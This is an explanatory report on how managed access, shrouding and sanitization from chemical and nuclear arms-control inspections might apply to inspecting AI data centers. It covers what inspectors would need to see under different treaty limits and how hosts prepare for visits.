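# Shrouding, escorted routes and sanitization in inspections of AI data centers

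## Managed access and the inside of an AI data center

Managed access is a way of inspecting sites under an arms-control agreement. The inspectors and the host negotiate how far the inspectors may go. The host may protect secrets that the agreement does not concern, as long as it still helps to show that it complies. "Host" here means the inspected state and the company that operates the site, although the two do not always want the same thing. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, and the nuclear inspection rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both provide for managed access. If states agree on limits to artificial intelligence, their inspectors may need something similar for data centers, the buildings where companies train and run AI models.

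Inspectors have to see enough to judge whether the host complies, but even a fully compliant host may have a good deal to keep from a foreign team, such as the design of its computers, the names of its customers or the weak points in its security. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the same problem in the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections had real value because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for espionage. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that the parties signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checking. Daley expects the same trouble with AI, because each gain in assurance may expose something of strategic value and limiting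 that exposure leaves some doubt about compliance.

Nobody appears to have published a mock inspection of an AI data center. The text of the chemical and nuclear rules is settled, but applying them to racks of servers is extrapolation.

### The chemical-weapons rules

The most detailed rules are in Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Part X governs challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site requested by another state. The host must let the team in, but the two sides negotiate the extent and nature of access to each place.

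Paragraph 41 sets the starting point for that negotiation by requiring the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional obligations it has about proprietary rights or searches and seizures. The host may also take the measures it needs to protect national security, but it may not use any of these provisions to conceal a breach of the treaty. If the host gives less than full access, paragraph 42 requires it to make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion with other evidence.

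The inspectors may use only the methods they need to clarify the concern that led to the inspection, and they should start with the least intrusive ones. They may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. In a briefing before the inspection, the host may point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and the inspectors must take into account its proposals for protecting them.

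Paragraph 48 gives seven examples of protective measures. The list is open, so a host may propose others. The right-hand column below is extrapolation.

| Measure in paragraph 48 | Possible counterpart in an AI data center |
|---|---|
| (a) Removing sensitive papers from offices | Clearing network diagrams, customer lists and repair tickets from desks and walls |
| (b) Shrouding sensitive displays, stores and equipment | Covering wall screens and shelves of spare parts |
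| (c) Shrouding sensitive pieces of equipment, such as computers or electronics | Covering racks or single servers |
| (d) Logging off computers and turning off devices that indicate data | Logging off control-room workstations and blanking status panels |
| (e) Restricting sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present or absent | Letting an instrument report only whether a chip is of a declared type |
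| (f) Random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number or share of buildings, or of the contents of a building | Letting inspectors choose which halls, rows or racks they see |
| (g) In exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site | Sending one inspector into a room while the others wait outside |

Shrouding, in this vocabulary, means covering equipment, labels or displays so that inspectors cannot see them. Removing papers and logging off computers are forms of sanitization: the host takes away or switches off sensitive material before the inspectors come in. (Data center staff also use "sanitization" for erasing disks, which is a different matter.)

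Under paragraph 49, the host must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected breach, for instance by lifting part of a shroud.

Measures (c) and (d) suit a data center poorly. Inspectors at a chemical plant are looking for chemicals and often don't need to see the computers, but in an AI data center the computers are the subject of the agreement. A host could follow the list exactly by shrouding every rack and logging off every machine, and inspectors would learn almost nothing. The treaty guards against this by protecting only what is "not related to chemical weapons", and an AI agreement would need a similar phrase. The line would be harder to draw for AI, however, because the evidence and the trade secrets may well be in the same rack. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial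 Intelligence?*, also point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

### The nuclear rules

The nuclear counterpart is Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text the IAEA uses to obtain wider access than routine inspections provide. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the protocol to 1991, when events in Iraq set off an intensive review of the inspection system. A committee negotiated the final text in 1996 and 1997. Visits under the protocol are called complementary access, and much of their purpose is to look for what a state has not declared.

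Article 7, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints, is short. If a state asks for managed access, it and the IAEA must arrange it, for any of three purposes:

- to keep information that would help others build nuclear weapons from spreading;
- to meet safety or physical protection requirements;
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

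Managed access arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the location. A state may use its regular declarations to tell the IAEA where it expects to ask for managed access.

That standard is more demanding than the chemical one. Chemical inspectors on a challenge inspection have a stated suspicion to clear up. IAEA inspectors may have to satisfy themselves that something is absent, and each covered object makes this harder. Inspectors searching a data center for undeclared AI chips would face the same problem as the IAEA.

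Article 7 lists no measures, so states work out their own practice. The American version is in *Scope and conduct of complementary access* in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations. No visit may take place without a US Government "Host Team", which applies managed access. The regulation's examples are removing papers from offices and shrouding displays, stores and equipment, which match the first two measures on the chemical list almost word for word. If the IAEA team cannot achieve its aims under these restrictions, the Host Team must make every reasonable effort to offer alternative means.

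A visit begins with a briefing of at most an hour. The inspectors may then look at the areas that the Host Team's leader agrees to after consulting the site's representative. They normally may not read financial, sales, pricing, personnel or patent data, or most research data. No document, photograph or sample may leave the site without the Host Team's consent. The site's owner or operator must identify any technology under military export control as soon as practicable after learning of the visit.

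Some of this would carry over easily to a data center, but the rule on research data would not. The logs of a training run are research data in the ordinary sense, and they are also among the best evidence of what the chips have been doing. An AI agreement that copied the American rule unchanged would keep inspectors from seeing the logs unless the host made an exception.

The American regulation also aims to protect activities of "direct national security significance", a purpose missing from Article 7, and it forbids giving the IAEA any information of that kind. The United States could insist on this because the IAEA's board let the nuclear-weapon states choose which of the protocol's measures to accept, while it asked other states with comprehensive inspection agreements to accept them all. The American rules are therefore a guide to what a powerful host is willing to grant. That may be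 the relevant case for AI, because the United States and China would be the most important hosts.

### From the gate to the rack

Few outsiders have walked through a working AI data center. A reporter asked several companies for a tour for Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026). Some refused, and others wanted a non-disclosure agreement first. Server halls are typically closed to visitors anyway. The rest of this section therefore relies heavily on what operators choose to publish.

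From the road, a data center looks like a very large, windowless warehouse. Electrical substations and either cooling towers or rows of industrial air conditioners stand nearby. An Axios reporter counted almost 40 backup diesel generators at a single building in Virginia. Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security* describes six layers of protection, beginning with signs and fencing at the property line, followed by an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, thermal cameras and guards on patrol.

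The third layer is the security lobby at the building's entrance, where everyone who enters passes several checkpoints with identity badges and iris scans. *Data hall risks for owners*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), treats any device that can store, record or transmit text, images or sound as a security risk, and suggests that visitors might hand in their phones before entering sensitive areas. An inspection team would want to bring in cameras and measuring instruments, which this guidance is meant to control.

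Hardware regularly enters and leaves a data center through its loading dock. Microsoft's *We live in the cloud* describes centers that take in the company's retired servers, dismantle them and find new uses for the parts. Google destroys storage devices on site in a locked "crusher room", its sixth layer of security. A truckload of servers being removed to hide them from inspectors would look much like one going to recycling, so exit monitoring, the recording or checking of what leaves a site, would matter at a data center.

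Inside, staff monitor the building from control rooms. Google has a security operations center staffed day and night. Microsoft's operations room covers more than security. Technicians and AI software there track hundreds of thousands of data points a day on power, cooling, network and security. At Google's control stations, staff also take calls from colleagues in the field, check repair tickets and authorize repairs. A room where staff monitor the state of machines, networks and alarms is called a network operations center.

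The data halls are the rooms that hold the computers. Entering one at Google takes several forms of authentication. The computers sit in long rows of racks, which are closet-sized cabinets. Fans pull cool air in at the front of each rack and push hot air out at the back. To keep the two apart, operators arrange the rows so that the fronts face a cold aisle and the backs face a hot one. At the Equinix site in ServeTheHome's *Touring the Center of the Internet and an AI Data Center*, walls seal off the hot aisles and the rest of the room serves as the cold aisle. The air in Microsoft's hot aisles is above 100 degrees Fahrenheit (38 °C). A visitor who stays in the cold aisle sees only the fronts of the machines and usually misses much of the cabling, which is at the back.

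AI racks differ from ordinary ones mainly in how much power they draw. *AI's Engine Room* (Schulz, 2025) gives figures of 100 kilowatts for an AI rack and 5–10 kilowatts for an ordinary one. The difference comes from accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as graphics processors (GPUs), which use up to 1.2 kilowatts each. Fans alone cannot remove that much heat, so pipes bring liquid coolant to the racks.

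Most of the machinery for power and cooling is outside the halls. Microsoft's data centers have a mechanical area for cooling equipment, batteries and generators. For each megawatt of computing capacity, Microsoft generally installs slightly more than a megawatt of backup. The NPSA asks owners whether building-services equipment is outside the hall, because technicians then have less need to go in. Inspectors could likewise examine the power supply and cooling without entering the hall.

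Cables from the servers run to a network room, which joins the building to the operator's wider network. Buildings with many customers also have meet-me rooms, where telecommunications companies connect their lines to the customers' equipment. Operators restrict access to meet-me rooms so tightly that, in the NPSA's view, they may decide not to let even their own customers in to view the security arrangements.

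The last barrier is at the rack itself. According to Google, anyone on the floor of a conventional data center can reach the front panels and plug in a memory stick. Google locks some of its racks in secure enclosures. If a door alarm goes off and a machine's case is opened, Google's systems can shut down sensitive services, wipe the exposed data, cut the rack off from the network and move its work to other machines, even in another data center. Google built this to stop thieves, but opening such a rack for an inspector could also trigger it. The host would have to disarm the system beforehand to avoid the risk of wiping the evidence the inspector asked to see.

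### One company's hall and a shared hall

Managed access depends heavily on who owns the machines in the room. Microsoft and Google run halls that hold only their own machines, so one company knows what the racks are doing and can decide what to show inspectors. Its customers rent computing power over the internet but have no equipment in the hall and no physical access to it.

Other operators, such as Equinix and Digital Realty, rent out space. A customer that rents an entire hall usually handles its own security. *The data hall*, guidance from the NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, describes this as a second perimeter within the first. Smaller customers share a hall, and each one's racks are often enclosed in a locked mesh customer cage. Both British agencies warn customers that people they don't know may have access to the same room.

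An inspection of a shared hall therefore involves more parties than the treaties provide for. The state has accepted the inspection, but the operator controls the building and a customer may hold the key to the cage. That customer may have nothing to do with AI, and it may compete with the company under suspicion. The NPSA also recommends that owners leave racks and rooms unlabelled, or use coded labels that an attacker could not interpret, so an escorted inspector may not be able to tell which racks belong to which company.

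### An example hall

The worked examples in later sections all use an invented hall of 400 racks, in 20 rows of 20. The host has declared the hall to the inspectors, but up to 20 of the racks, or 5 percent, may contain undeclared accelerators. These racks might fill a single row or be scattered among the rest.

At Schulz's figure of 100 kilowatts per rack, the hall draws 40 megawatts, including 2 megawatts for the 20 doubtful racks. The engineer who showed Axios around valued one AI rack at about $1 million, so the hall's racks would be worth about $400 million and the doubtful ones about $20 million.

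Whether twenty racks are enough to worry about depends on the limits in the agreement, and the most detailed published draft sets those low. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft would require states to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, and would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform that many.

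A 100-kilowatt rack can power at most about 80 accelerators of 1.2 kilowatts each, so 20 racks could hold up to 1,600. If each did only the work of one H100 and ran as efficiently as in the estimate, together they would be a hundred times faster than the 16 H100s and would reach the banned total in about a week. The 1,600 is a rough upper limit, since other equipment in the racks also needs power. Even so, under limits like these an inspector could check 95 percent of the hall and still miss a serious violation.

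### Proposals for inspecting AI data centers

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors a large role. Declared sites would be open to physical inspection and subject to continuous verification, which may include resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. Sites sensitive for national security might have more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners, which amounts to managed access. States would also try to keep AI chips and unrelated computers in separate facilities, so that inspected buildings would contain less to hide. Suspected sites would be subject to challenge inspections modeled on those for chemical weapons, up to 20 a year in any one country. Each would need the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

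Other authors want inspectors for narrower tasks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers inspections for undeclared clusters and checks of building designs to ensure that a data center has no hidden rooms for undeclared machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides watch the entrances through which chips come and go, and estimates that this would be feasible in under two years. Daley's hypothetical US–Chinese agreement relies mainly on tamper-evident records of chip use, and a joint secretariat would request managed access when the evidence pointed to a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties, likewise rely first on continuous monitoring and use on-site inspection as a backstop. They would let anomalies in the monitoring data trigger challenge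 inspections automatically, because states have tended not to demand them when a great power backs the suspect.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more cautious about timing, with trial audits and inspections of data centers coming only in its fifth phase and only for the largest clusters. The paper bases this caution on two precedents. The IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. AI companies could be expected to do the same.

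Sending inspectors into a data center requires no new technology, but catching a host that is trying to deceive them is difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. The review also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues. The top level combines short-notice inspections with hardware tests and monitoring meant to catch active deception. They consider the highest levels of assurance not yet feasible.

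As of early December 2026, no international regime for inspecting AI data centers is in force. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* on November 24 that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will take more research and testing. Official talks are at an earlier stage. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in September that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Beijing had not said at the time whether it would accept.

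## What a data hall reveals and what inspectors need to see

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let a film crew into Colossus, its cluster of about 100,000 accelerators in Memphis. ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, the account of that visit, is probably the closest public equivalent to an inspector's walk through a large AI hall. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, the crew could film only the part of the system that used hardware from Supermicro, the server maker that sponsored the video. Musk and his team reviewed the footage in advance, and the crew blurred some of it at xAI's request. Viewers still learned which accelerators the cluster uses, how many fit in a rack and how fast the network is.

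Inspectors would learn at least as much, and their governments would have specialists to interpret it. Disclosure could harm the operator's customers, its chip suppliers or the state as well as the operator, since some of what is on view concerns them.

### What a trained visitor can learn by eye

A visitor who recognizes the server can easily work out the number of accelerators. A Colossus rack holds eight servers with eight Nvidia H100s each, or 64 accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *First in-depth look at Elon Musk's 100,000 GPU AI cluster* reports over 1,500 racks, which gives at least 96,000 accelerators, close to the advertised total. If an operator has not advertised its total, a competitor could use the same calculation to estimate how large a model the company can train, and a foreign government could add the hall to its estimate of a rival country's capacity.

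Nvidia's systems are easy to recognize. The one Axios saw in a test hall was gold. Nvidia sells these systems openly, so it loses little when a visitor identifies one, but the state being inspected may lose more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in a research group's directory of data centers, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and runs on Huawei's own Ascend 910B and 910C chips. An inspector who read the labels there could confirm this estimate, and the United States would then know more about how well China manages without American chips.

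Custom hardware is more sensitive, because rivals may not know it exists. Around 2010, Google was renting cages in an Equinix data center. Chris Sharp, who worked for Equinix, recalled that Google unscrewed the light bulbs in its cages, asked for the overhead lights to be turned off and sent in staff wearing miners' headlamps. Sharp presumed that they were installing equipment they did not want anyone to see, according to Gizmodo. Google declined to comment.

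An engineer can judge from the power cables and coolant pipes roughly how much electricity a closed rack uses, and so whether it is likely to hold accelerators. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that Nvidia's NVL72 rack fits 72 accelerators into a cabinet a little over two meters tall. A rival could tell from such density how modern the operator's hardware is.

Labels carry more specific information. A rack label may include the name of a customer that would rather keep the location of its machines private. Serial numbers and barcodes identify individual machines, and anyone with the supplier's sales records could trace them to an order. If a supplier numbers its chips in sequence, inspectors who saw enough of the numbers might estimate the supplier's total output, as Allied statisticians did with German tanks in the Second World War.

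Each accelerator at Colossus has its own 400-gigabit network link, and each server has a ninth link for its ordinary processors, which use a separate set of switches. ServeTheHome reports that technicians cut every fiber to length and label it. An engineer could work out how many accelerators can train one model together by following the cables or by reading a port map, which shows which socket each cable goes into. This would reveal the operator's expensive know-how. If the hall does government work, it would also harm the state, because the same map shows a saboteur which switches matter most.

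A host reveals little by showing inspectors its outdoor power and cooling equipment, because satellites can already photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group estimates a data center's power from its fans. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. It expects 80 percent of its estimates of computing equipment's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has also made mistakes, once calculating an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site after misidentifying the type of cooler.

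Cooling parts inside the servers are more sensitive. Supermicro cools four switch chips on its circuit board with a custom block that ServeTheHome describes as unique. Supermicro advertised the block, but another supplier might fear that a rival would copy such a design after looking closely at an open server.

Published tours give little detail about whiteboards, status lights or where guards stand, so we can only infer what a visitor could learn from seeing them. A whiteboard may list project names, deadlines or faults, whose disclosure could harm the operator or a customer. A status light typically shows only whether a machine has power, a connection or a fault, but a visitor who saw hundreds of fault lights could guess how reliable the hardware is. Knowing where guards, cameras and alarms are would help anyone planning theft or sabotage, so both the operator and the state have reason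 to hide their positions.

### What inspectors need under three kinds of rule

An agreement might cap the number of accelerators, ban clusters that states have not declared, or limit what accelerators are used for.

Under a cap, inspectors must determine how many accelerators a hall contains and which models they are, since one new chip may count for several old ones. The nearest existing practice is in export controls, where US officials check that chips sold abroad are still where the buyer said they would be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such a visit could work in a data center. The company first hands over an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map and shipping records. On site, the inspectors count the chips, read the serial numbers of a random sample and consult the company's equipment database. They also photograph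 what they have checked, recording the time and place.

Even an honest host's inventory will go out of date. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. If the 400-rack example hall held 64 accelerators per rack, as Colossus does, it would contain 25,600, and at that rate about 115 serial numbers would change each year.

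A dishonest host can fake serial numbers. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes an indictment, unsealed in March 2026, that accuses three men of diverting servers to China. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspection after the real servers had gone to China. Before a visit by the US Commerce Department, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas and their boxes. The law presumes the men innocent.

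The replicas were in a warehouse, where nobody expects servers to be running. In a working hall, replicas would also have to draw power and give off heat, though an electric heater can do both. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether machines work and to examine the stickers for tampering. A stronger but slower check is to have a powered-on chip prove its identity with a built-in cryptographic key.

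A host under a cap could use replicas to make the chip count match its declaration while the real chips ran elsewhere. It could also pass off extra accelerators as ordinary equipment. Inspectors would therefore need a way to check racks that supposedly contain no accelerators.

To enforce a ban on undeclared clusters, inspectors must look for accelerators missing from the host's declaration, and much of that search happens before anyone enters a building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. As the permitted amount of computing falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail. Epoch AI, which searches mainly with public sources and satellite images, estimates that its catalogue covered 46 percent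 of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

The 20 doubtful racks in the example hall use 2 megawatts, so satellites might miss them even if they stood alone. The whole hall uses 40 megawatts, and an estimate from above that is off by a factor of 1.4 could put it anywhere from 29 to 56. That range is too wide to reveal a 2-megawatt difference. Inspectors would have to go inside, compare the rooms with the declared floor plan and see where the power and coolant go.

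Inspectors would also have to check that racks listed as storage really are storage. At Colossus, ServeTheHome's reporter was struck by how similar some of the storage servers looked to the ordinary computing servers. Inspectors would also need to know which racks are connected to each other, because 20 scattered racks may work as one cluster. They would not need to know what any of the machines were computing.

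A limit on use might forbid large training runs but allow inference, which means running existing models, on the same accelerators. For most rules of this kind, much of the problem is finding out which models, data and code the accelerators ran, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Rack labels don't show this. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting the information with network taps, devices that capture the traffic between machines. Because the records would contain business secrets and customer data, the host would keep them and give the other side only signed hashes, short codes that would expose any later change to the records.

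Under such a scheme, inspectors would still have to check in the hall that the taps were in place and that no cable bypassed them. To do this, they would need to see the network layout.

### Sorting the items

The table sorts the items by relevance and sensitivity. "Cover" means an item is sensitive and inspectors do not need to see it. "Show" means they need to see it and the host loses little by showing it. "Negotiate" means the item is both relevant and sensitive. These judgments are extrapolation, and a host might dispute some of them.

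| What is on view | Who may be harmed | Cap on accelerators | Ban on undeclared clusters | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor power and cooling equipment | Operator, slightly | Show | Show | Show |
| Rack numbers and positions | Operator, slightly | Show | Show | Show |
| Lights that show whether a machine has power | Operator, slightly | Show | Show | Show |
| Accelerator models and custom hardware | Operator, supplier, state | Negotiate | Negotiate | Negotiate |
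| Number of accelerators and rack density | Operator, state | Negotiate | Negotiate | Negotiate |
| Serial numbers and barcodes | Operator, supplier | Negotiate | Negotiate | Negotiate |
| Network layout, cable tags and port maps | Operator, state | Cover | Negotiate | Negotiate |
| Customer names | Customer | Cover | Cover | Negotiate |
| Screens that show running jobs | Operator, customer | Cover | Cover | Negotiate |
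| Whiteboards | Operator, customer | Cover | Cover | Cover |
| Cooling parts inside servers | Supplier | Cover | Cover | Cover |
| Positions of guards, cameras and alarms | Operator, state | Cover | Cover | Cover |

The network layout does not matter under a cap that counts every accelerator, whatever it connects to. Customer names matter only under a limit on use, where inspectors may want to compare a customer's declared purpose with its actual business. Avellar and Grunewald suggest this check for exported chips but rate its effectiveness as low. Guards are hard to cover, so their entry means keeping inspectors away from sensitive positions.

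### Why so much is both secret and relevant

Under a limit on use, half of the items need negotiation. The accelerators, their number and the connections between them are in this group because they determine what the operator can do commercially, and an AI agreement would limit the same things. They also account for most of the cost. Epoch AI's cost model assigns servers and networking $26 billion of the $38 billion needed for each gigawatt of computing equipment.

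At a chemical plant, inspectors can still look for a banned substance in tanks, pipes and samples after the host has covered its computers. Even there, secrets and evidence can overlap, since an unusual reactor may be both a trade secret and a reason for suspicion. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reported a widely shared view that the draft convention could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms-control agreement.

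Greco's account of older agreements shows that inspectors have relied heavily on physical differences. Nuclear inspectors kept accounts of only three materials, plutonium, thorium and uranium, and radioactivity made these easier to detect. The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks and other heavy weapons, let hosts refuse access to any container less than two meters in height, width, length or diameter. This rule made sense because a tank would not fit in such a container. An AI rack is less than a meter wide, so under the same rule a host could refuse access to every rack in the hall.

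A port map illustrates the trade-off that Daley describes, following the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors could use the map to look for a hidden cluster, and their government could keep it to plan an attack on the network.

Negotiators can agree to partial disclosure. A draft classification that Greco describes included a category of information that inspectors could not take away from the site. A similar rule might let inspectors read a port map or a list of serial numbers in the building but not copy it, although they would still remember some of what they read.

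### How much a walk through a hall can prove

Researchers disagree about how far inspectors in the building can make up for technology that does not yet exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that many ideal technical solutions are not feasible yet, but argues that more access, such as physical inspection, "can often substitute" for them. Inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none left. According to the paper, this could start immediately if states allowed it.

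Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already keep inspectors in private businesses. American meat producers, for instance, may not slaughter animals unless federal inspection staff are present.

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the main difficulty is for a state to show convincingly which rules its computers follow when other states have no reliable way to observe this. They think rules on data center computations can't be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort. One route would be to install special verification hardware in data centers and build another data center that both sides have checked and can use for confidential tests.

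The visit to Colossus illustrates their point. The crew could not open a server because the machines were busy with training jobs, which the reporter presumably learned from the hosts. The racks would have looked much the same if they had been answering users' questions. An inspector who recorded every serial number in that room would not have learned whether a training run was within an agreed limit.

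The two sides overlap, and they disagree largely about which rule inspectors are supposed to check. Aaron Scher co-wrote both *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verification for International AI Governance*. The first paper also acknowledges that it would be difficult to identify the work of accelerators from measures such as power use if a state were trying to cheat.

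The case for physical access is strong for a cap, because inspectors can count accelerators, test them and watch the exits. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective for checking where chips are. To check what chips are used for, they suggest comparing customers' declared uses with their business and auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They propose no inspections of the hall for this purpose.

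Access helps with undeclared clusters only after someone has worked out where to look. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Inspectors have better prospects inside a declared building, where they can open doors and follow pipes, but they can still miss accelerators in racks they are not allowed to open.

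A limit on use favors the skeptics, unless the limit has a visible effect on the hardware. The simplest example is an order to switch the machines off, since inspectors could tell that a rack had no power without knowing anything about its software. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects in the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubts. However, the host would also lose all the permitted uses of its machines, which better technology could avoid.

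Both *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and the draft by Scher and colleagues include the less drastic option of restricting the network. Accelerators that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, whereas sending text answers to users requires very little. A host could divide its hall into groups of, say, 128 accelerators, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. At Colossus, 128 accelerators fill two racks and have a combined 51.2 terabits per second of network links. Inspectors could check and monitor the slow links without seeing any code, although they would have to see the cabling.

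Slow links would not prevent training inside a group. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a group of 128 H100s could reach the training limit in their draft in about three months without using its outside links. The method therefore suits a ban on much larger training runs. To enforce a limit as low as theirs, inspectors would need either smaller groups or evidence of what the accelerators were computing.

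## Covering racks, labels and screens

After a host decides what to hide in a data hall, its staff usually have to hide it while the machines are running. American officials have made similar preparations since the 1990s, but to protect missiles and nuclear research.

### The preparation routine

The US Department of Defense set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP) in 1990 to help sites prepare for foreign inspectors. The department's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) sets out each agency's role. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency recruits and trains teams that help military sites and defense contractors on request. The National Security Agency lends information security specialists, and the Defense Intelligence Agency analyzes published literature and aerial or satellite images. Companies outside the defense industry can also get advice, but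 may have to pay for it. An AI agreement would probably need a similar service, since data center operators have little experience with foreign inspectors.

The Range Commanders Council's *Operations Security Guide* (2011), written for American military test ranges, reprints the program's method. The method builds on operations security, the military practice of denying an adversary small clues that together reveal a secret. Ordinary operations security relies mainly on fences and procedures to keep outsiders away, but an inspection lets them in, so the program added two steps, "susceptibility" and "probability", to the usual five. Susceptibility presumably covers whether inspectors will come near a secret, and probability how likely they are to learn it.

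Under this method, a protective measure must cost less than the information is worth, attract as little attention as possible, and still let inspectors verify that the protected item is not a compliance concern. The last requirement makes the method suitable for managed access. For ordinary military purposes, the same guide also allows deception, such as giving an adversary a false explanation for a clue, and attacks on the adversary's means of collecting information. A host under an inspection agreement would have to give up both. A false label might protect a customer's name as well as a strip of tape does, but inspectors who discovered it would have reason to distrust every other label in the hall.

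Combined with advice from the laboratories described below, the routine for a data center might look like this:

1. List what is sensitive. The operator asks its engineers, customers and suppliers what a visitor must not see, and the state adds its own items.
2. Walk the site as an inspector would. Someone who did not write the list follows the likely route and notes everything they can read, count or recognize.
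3. Choose a treatment for each item: remove it, switch it off, cover it or leave it alone.
4. Carry out the plan. An engineer who knows the machines approves anything that touches a running rack.
5. Walk the site again. Covers slip, screens wake up, and moving one object may expose another.
6. Record every cover, so that the escorts can explain it when the inspectors ask.

### Rehearsals at American laboratories

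Before the U.S. version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol took effect in January 2009, the Department of Energy rehearsed visits at its national laboratories. *Results of the U.S.-only Field Trial at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (Rosine and Kovacic, 2004) describes an early exercise in Tennessee that simulated a visit about nuclear fuel research. The trial tested the preparations for weaknesses and helped define who was in charge and how the organizations involved would communicate. A data center would need to settle the same questions, so that if an inspector asks what is behind a cover, the escort knows whether the operator, the customer or the government decides how to answer.

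A larger exercise followed in the fall of 2008. Staff from the Los Alamos and Brookhaven laboratories played IAEA inspectors at Livermore, Idaho and Oak Ridge. According to *Training program to prepare the U.S. DOE laboratories*, Livermore represented nuclear weapons laboratories, Idaho nuclear energy laboratories, and Oak Ridge science laboratories and environmental management sites.

The mock inspectors did much of their work before they arrived. *NGSI Student Activities in Open Source Information Analysis* (Sandoval, Uribe and colleagues, 2009) describes how student interns compared each laboratory's draft declaration with scientific papers, staff profiles, news reports and satellite images. They checked, for example, that the declared building and room existed and could house the declared work. The team sent its questions in the style of an official IAEA letter and gave the laboratory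 the IAEA's usual time to answer. It then announced a visit, even where the answers were good enough, because the laboratories needed the practice. During the visits, the laboratories rehearsed issuing badges, applying managed access, answering questions and keeping the site secure.

The laboratories found the training extremely useful, and Sandoval and colleagues conclude that it left the laboratories well prepared. But these researchers were on the team that ran it, and they do not report whether the mock inspectors saw anything they were not supposed to see, or whether managed access ever kept the inspectors from resolving a question. The exercise is good evidence that a host can learn the routine, but weak evidence that the routine protects secrets or lets inspectors detect cheating.

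A data center operator should also expect inspectors to have seen whatever is public. Covering a server model already shown in the Colossus film, for instance, would protect little and might look evasive.

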